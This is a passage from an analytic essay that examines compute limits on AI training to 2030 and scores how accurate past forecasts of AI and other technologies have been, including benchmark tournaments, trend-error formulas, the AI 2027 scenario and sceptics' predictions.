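All of these forecasts assume that developers can keep adding compute. In August 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training runs could grow fourfold a year until the end of the decade and reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint in 2030 | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
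|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It would use more compute than GPT-4's training run by about the same factor that GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's.

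Electricity was the tightest constraint. Epoch AI expected a run of that size to need about 6 gigawatts and thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts possible by 2030. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts for computing equipment, so the industry had almost reached the bottom of that range four years early. To reach 6 gigawatts by the end of 2030, power would have to grow from there by about 54% a year, whether at one site or several.

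Chips may be harder to supply. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the chip supply doubles every year. A run that starts with 1% of the supply would need all of it in 6.6 years. Training would reach the limit sooner than that, because the same chips are also needed to serve customers, run experiments and do the reinforcement learning that o1 created demand for.

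The money looks attainable if investors stay willing. In 2025 a billion dollars bought about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If performance per dollar keeps growing 49% a year, the same amount will buy about 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2030, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will cost about $70 billion, not counting experiments. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. It made an operating loss that quarter, so these commitments depend on revenue it does not have yet.

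Text is scarcer. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text a few times, train on images and video, or have models write new material. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs text, so it eases the shortage more in programming and mathematics than in other areas.

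The largest training runs kept to Epoch AI's trend of fourfold annual growth for about a year after the study. The compute used in the largest known run grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but no larger run was publicly known by July 2026. Grok 4 used a quarter of the roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend implied for that date. Growing from that level after July 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require a 3.8-fold increase each year. None of the four constraints seems to have caused the pause. Companies were putting more of their chips into reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

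## How accurate trend forecasts have been

Projections of training compute to 2030 assume that a trend measured over a few years will hold for several more. Forecasters have made the same assumption about AI and many other technologies, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to measure how far off they were.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 for their paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, or an estimate close enough for Armstrong to reduce it to a single year. They used the dates to test two common jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of it. The second joke, that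 AI is always 15 to 25 years away, had more support, since 34 of the 95 dates were 16 to 25 years after the prediction.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, but they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert intuition, so Moravec and Kurzweil appeared on both sides of the comparison. When Armstrong sorted the predictors by occupation, 54% of the dates from researchers who worked specifically on AGI lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers.

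AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cuts the list to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not about general AI. People who made predictions before 2000 expected to wait about as long as people who made them later. This is limited evidence against the forecasts, because most were made within twenty years of one another and the median predicted date is 2037, so it is too early to say whether most of them are wrong.

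AI's reputation for overoptimism comes mainly from the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known predictions to their sources and put the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some forecasts from that period were indeed too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

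Other famous examples are unreliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains many other errors. Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the field's founders. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away, and only 27% expected it within twenty. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports the same contrast between the survey and well-remembered public statements.

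Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. The collection has only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power. The early failures are therefore evidence against the intuitions of a few founders, who had no trend to extrapolate, but only weak evidence about forecasts that start from measurements.

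### Trends in other technologies

Prices of ordinary products provide a much larger sample. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecast with what happened. The two most important formulas were:

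**Moore's law, generalised: cost ∝ e^(−kt)**

**Wright's law: cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−w)**

Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their accuracy was similar because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law with exponent w gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of decline k = wg.

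Scaling laws resemble Wright's law more than Moore's law because they relate performance to an amount of compute instead of a date. A forecaster who wants a date still has to predict how fast compute will grow. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the errors of Wright's law and Moore's law usually had the same sign and a similar size, so switching between them would have fixed few bad forecasts.

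More elaborate formulas produced worse forecasts. One that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. Kurzweil's double-exponential curve also fitted a century of computing data, but its later forecasts were too high.

### How forecast errors grow

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works out how large the errors in trend forecasts should be. In its model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so one that raises the cost this year also raises it in every later year. A forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes and projects it t years ahead.

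Two errors then accumulate. The shocks of the next t years add K² × t to the variance of the forecast. The estimated average is also slightly wrong, with variance K² / m, and projecting it t years ahead multiplies that mistake by t, which adds K² × t² / m. Together:

**variance of the error = K² × (t + t²/m)**

For a forecast six years ahead, the bracket comes to:

from 6 yearly changes: 6 + 36/6 = 12

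from 30 yearly changes: 6 + 36/30 = 7.2

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 29% larger with the short record. Someone who projects the growth in training compute since 2020 to 2032 is roughly in the short-record case. Farmer and Lafond's full formula also multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate the noise, K, from the same data points. This raises the short record's figure from 12 to 20 and the longer record's from 7.2 to only 7.7, so much of the harm of a short record comes from the difficulty of estimating how noisy the trend is.

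Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with more than 6,000 hindcasts on 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because the shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction. Doubling the variance for transistors, whose price fell about 39% a year with a K of 0.24, gives these typical errors:

| Forecast six years ahead | Error in the price | Error in the date |
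|---|---|---|
| From 6 yearly changes | A factor of 3.2 | 2.4 years |
| From 30 yearly changes | A factor of 2.5 | 1.8 years |

Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. On average, K was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, so a fast trend does not give a more accurate date than a slow one. If AI trends are as noisy for their speed as these prices, METR's 2025 forecast of when models would reach a one-month time horizon was much too confident. METR used about six years of data to forecast a little over four years ahead, and its 80% range was about two years wide. The price record suggests a range more than seven years wide. Time horizons have since grown so fast that models may reach one month in 2027, before METR's range begins.

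The formula describes noise around a stable trend. The price records contain some changes of trend, which add to the measured errors, but Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved over the whole period. They dropped 13 of 66, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three, and the forecasters could not have known that nuclear power would later be excluded from the sample. The 3.4-month doubling time for AI training compute fitted five years of data but stopped holding at about the time OpenAI published it.

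A formula for costs also cannot test whether a given input will produce a given ability. Moravec's forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy was about right, but that did not show that a computer of that speed could do what a brain does.

### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Benchmarks test forecasts more directly, because forecasters can predict a score and check it a year later. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for the following years. For June 2022, their median forecast on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 12.7%, and the best model reached 50.3%. Their forecast on MMLU was 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately misleading pictures. The forecasters had little evidence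 for MATH beyond weak results from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the contest's software limited how wide a range they could enter.

Scoring these forecasts also requires deciding whether models may use tools, because allowing tools can turn a forecast that was too high into one that was too low. In the discussion of *AI forecasting two years in*, one commenter argued that models should not have a calculator for competition mathematics, because a program can solve many such problems by trying a thousand possible answers.

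The largest forecasting tournament on existential risk, which covered threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, took place in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the topics, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what happened in AI:

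| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the topics, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a program that extrapolated the current trend or one that assumed no change. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than trend extrapolation. These comparisons somewhat favor the simple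 programs, because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

Forecasters who followed AI closely did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
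| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

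The forecasters had an easier task because OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% at about the time they answered. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a good forecast of next year's scores is little evidence that the forecaster's date for AGI is right.

### AI 2027 after its first year

The *AI 2027* scenario contained enough numerical predictions for two of its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of events in the scenario takes 16 months. The estimate depends on the averaging method: in February, the median for individual predictions was 84%, but they preferred to average by category.

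The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual record was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated this effect at the start.

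The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecast's model, which makes the forecast look accurate. But they grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published chart, which contained an error, so a reader who relied on the chart would think the forecast was too fast.

Even at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's year of rapid self-improvement would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. That calculation assumes the scenario's later predictions will be about as accurate as its early ones, but only its predictions about products, benchmarks and spending could be checked in 2025, when the feedback loop that produces superintelligence in the scenario had hardly begun.

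### Too slow on benchmarks, mixed on the economy

Most forecasting errors for 2025 and 2026 were underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. In August 2025, Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most forecasts. The score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

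Todd attributes part of his error to assuming the wrong trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one in case the change was temporary. That was a reasonable compromise with so little data after the change, and he couldn't have worked out which rate would last from a formula for noise around a stable trend.

Company leaders mostly predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. Their forecasts were still more accurate than those of the superforecasters, whose scepticism had helped them on geopolitical questions.

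Revenue also exceeded most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI assisted in 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, slightly more than the expected 4%. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue can grow several-fold and still be small compared with a national economy.

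Bold predictions about particular jobs have done worse. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals still employ radiologists. Software can read many scans well, but hospitals also need someone to handle unusual cases, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility.

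### Predictions that AI would hit a limit

Sceptics' forecasts should be scored in the same way. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2020), examined over a thousand papers and found that progress in five areas, including image recognition and translation, relied heavily on increases in computing power. It concluded that progress along current lines was rapidly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. The researchers later estimated that halving the error rate in image recognition took more than 500 times as much compute, and that reducing the error rate on ImageNet to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

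They were right that each gain would need far more compute and that developers would need much more efficient methods, which have since arrived. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is that the compute image classifiers need halves every nine months. At that rate, the $100 billion cost would fall to about $1 billion in five years. The paper had allowed for this, since it described what would happen without better methods. Its tone was too pessimistic about funding, however, since investors have so far paid for far larger training runs.

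In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, that they do not measure comprehension or truthfulness, and that the field might already be close to diminishing returns. He recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His first two points still hold. Language models still invent facts, and no scaling law predicts how often. Developers have also given models calculators, programming tools and proof checkers, which is a partial version of what he proposed.

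The wall described in Marcus's 2022 essay did not appear. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far better than the models before it. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The 2022 essay was wrong on the timing, but nobody can grade it as closely as *AI 2027* because it gave no score or date at which its thesis would fail.

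In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, in a critique that Muehlhauser finds largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. The limits of current methods can show when progress will slow only if nobody replaces those methods first. Budget limits have been easier to predict. Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that if the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, its cost would soon exceed any budget.

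### Which forecasts get counted

None of these collections is a random sample. About 70% of the predictions that Muehlhauser examined came from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012, the first AI scientists, or a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s. People who volunteer a date in public also tend to have an early one. AI Impacts found that dates from surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people, although the groups were small and hard to match.

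Forecasters who grade their own predictions also choose which questions to answer. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. That record is unusually open, but how much skill the 48% hit rate reflects depends on how hard the questions were. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario, though they published the individual results for others to check.

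Forecasts also change in the retelling. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that newspapers presented 2027 as a confident prediction. The newspapers then compared it with the authors' newer median dates and reported a delay. But 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, and in a forecast with a long tail, like Legg's, the median is later than the most likely year even if nobody has changed their mind.

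Forecasters may appear to underestimate progress partly because of which benchmarks they are asked about. Researchers build a new test when models have nearly mastered the old one, and they usually choose problems just beyond the best models' abilities. Forecasting contests then focus on these tests, where scores are about to rise quickly, and seldom cover abilities that have barely improved in years. This selection can't explain the revenue figures, which were not chosen on the basis that they were about to rise.
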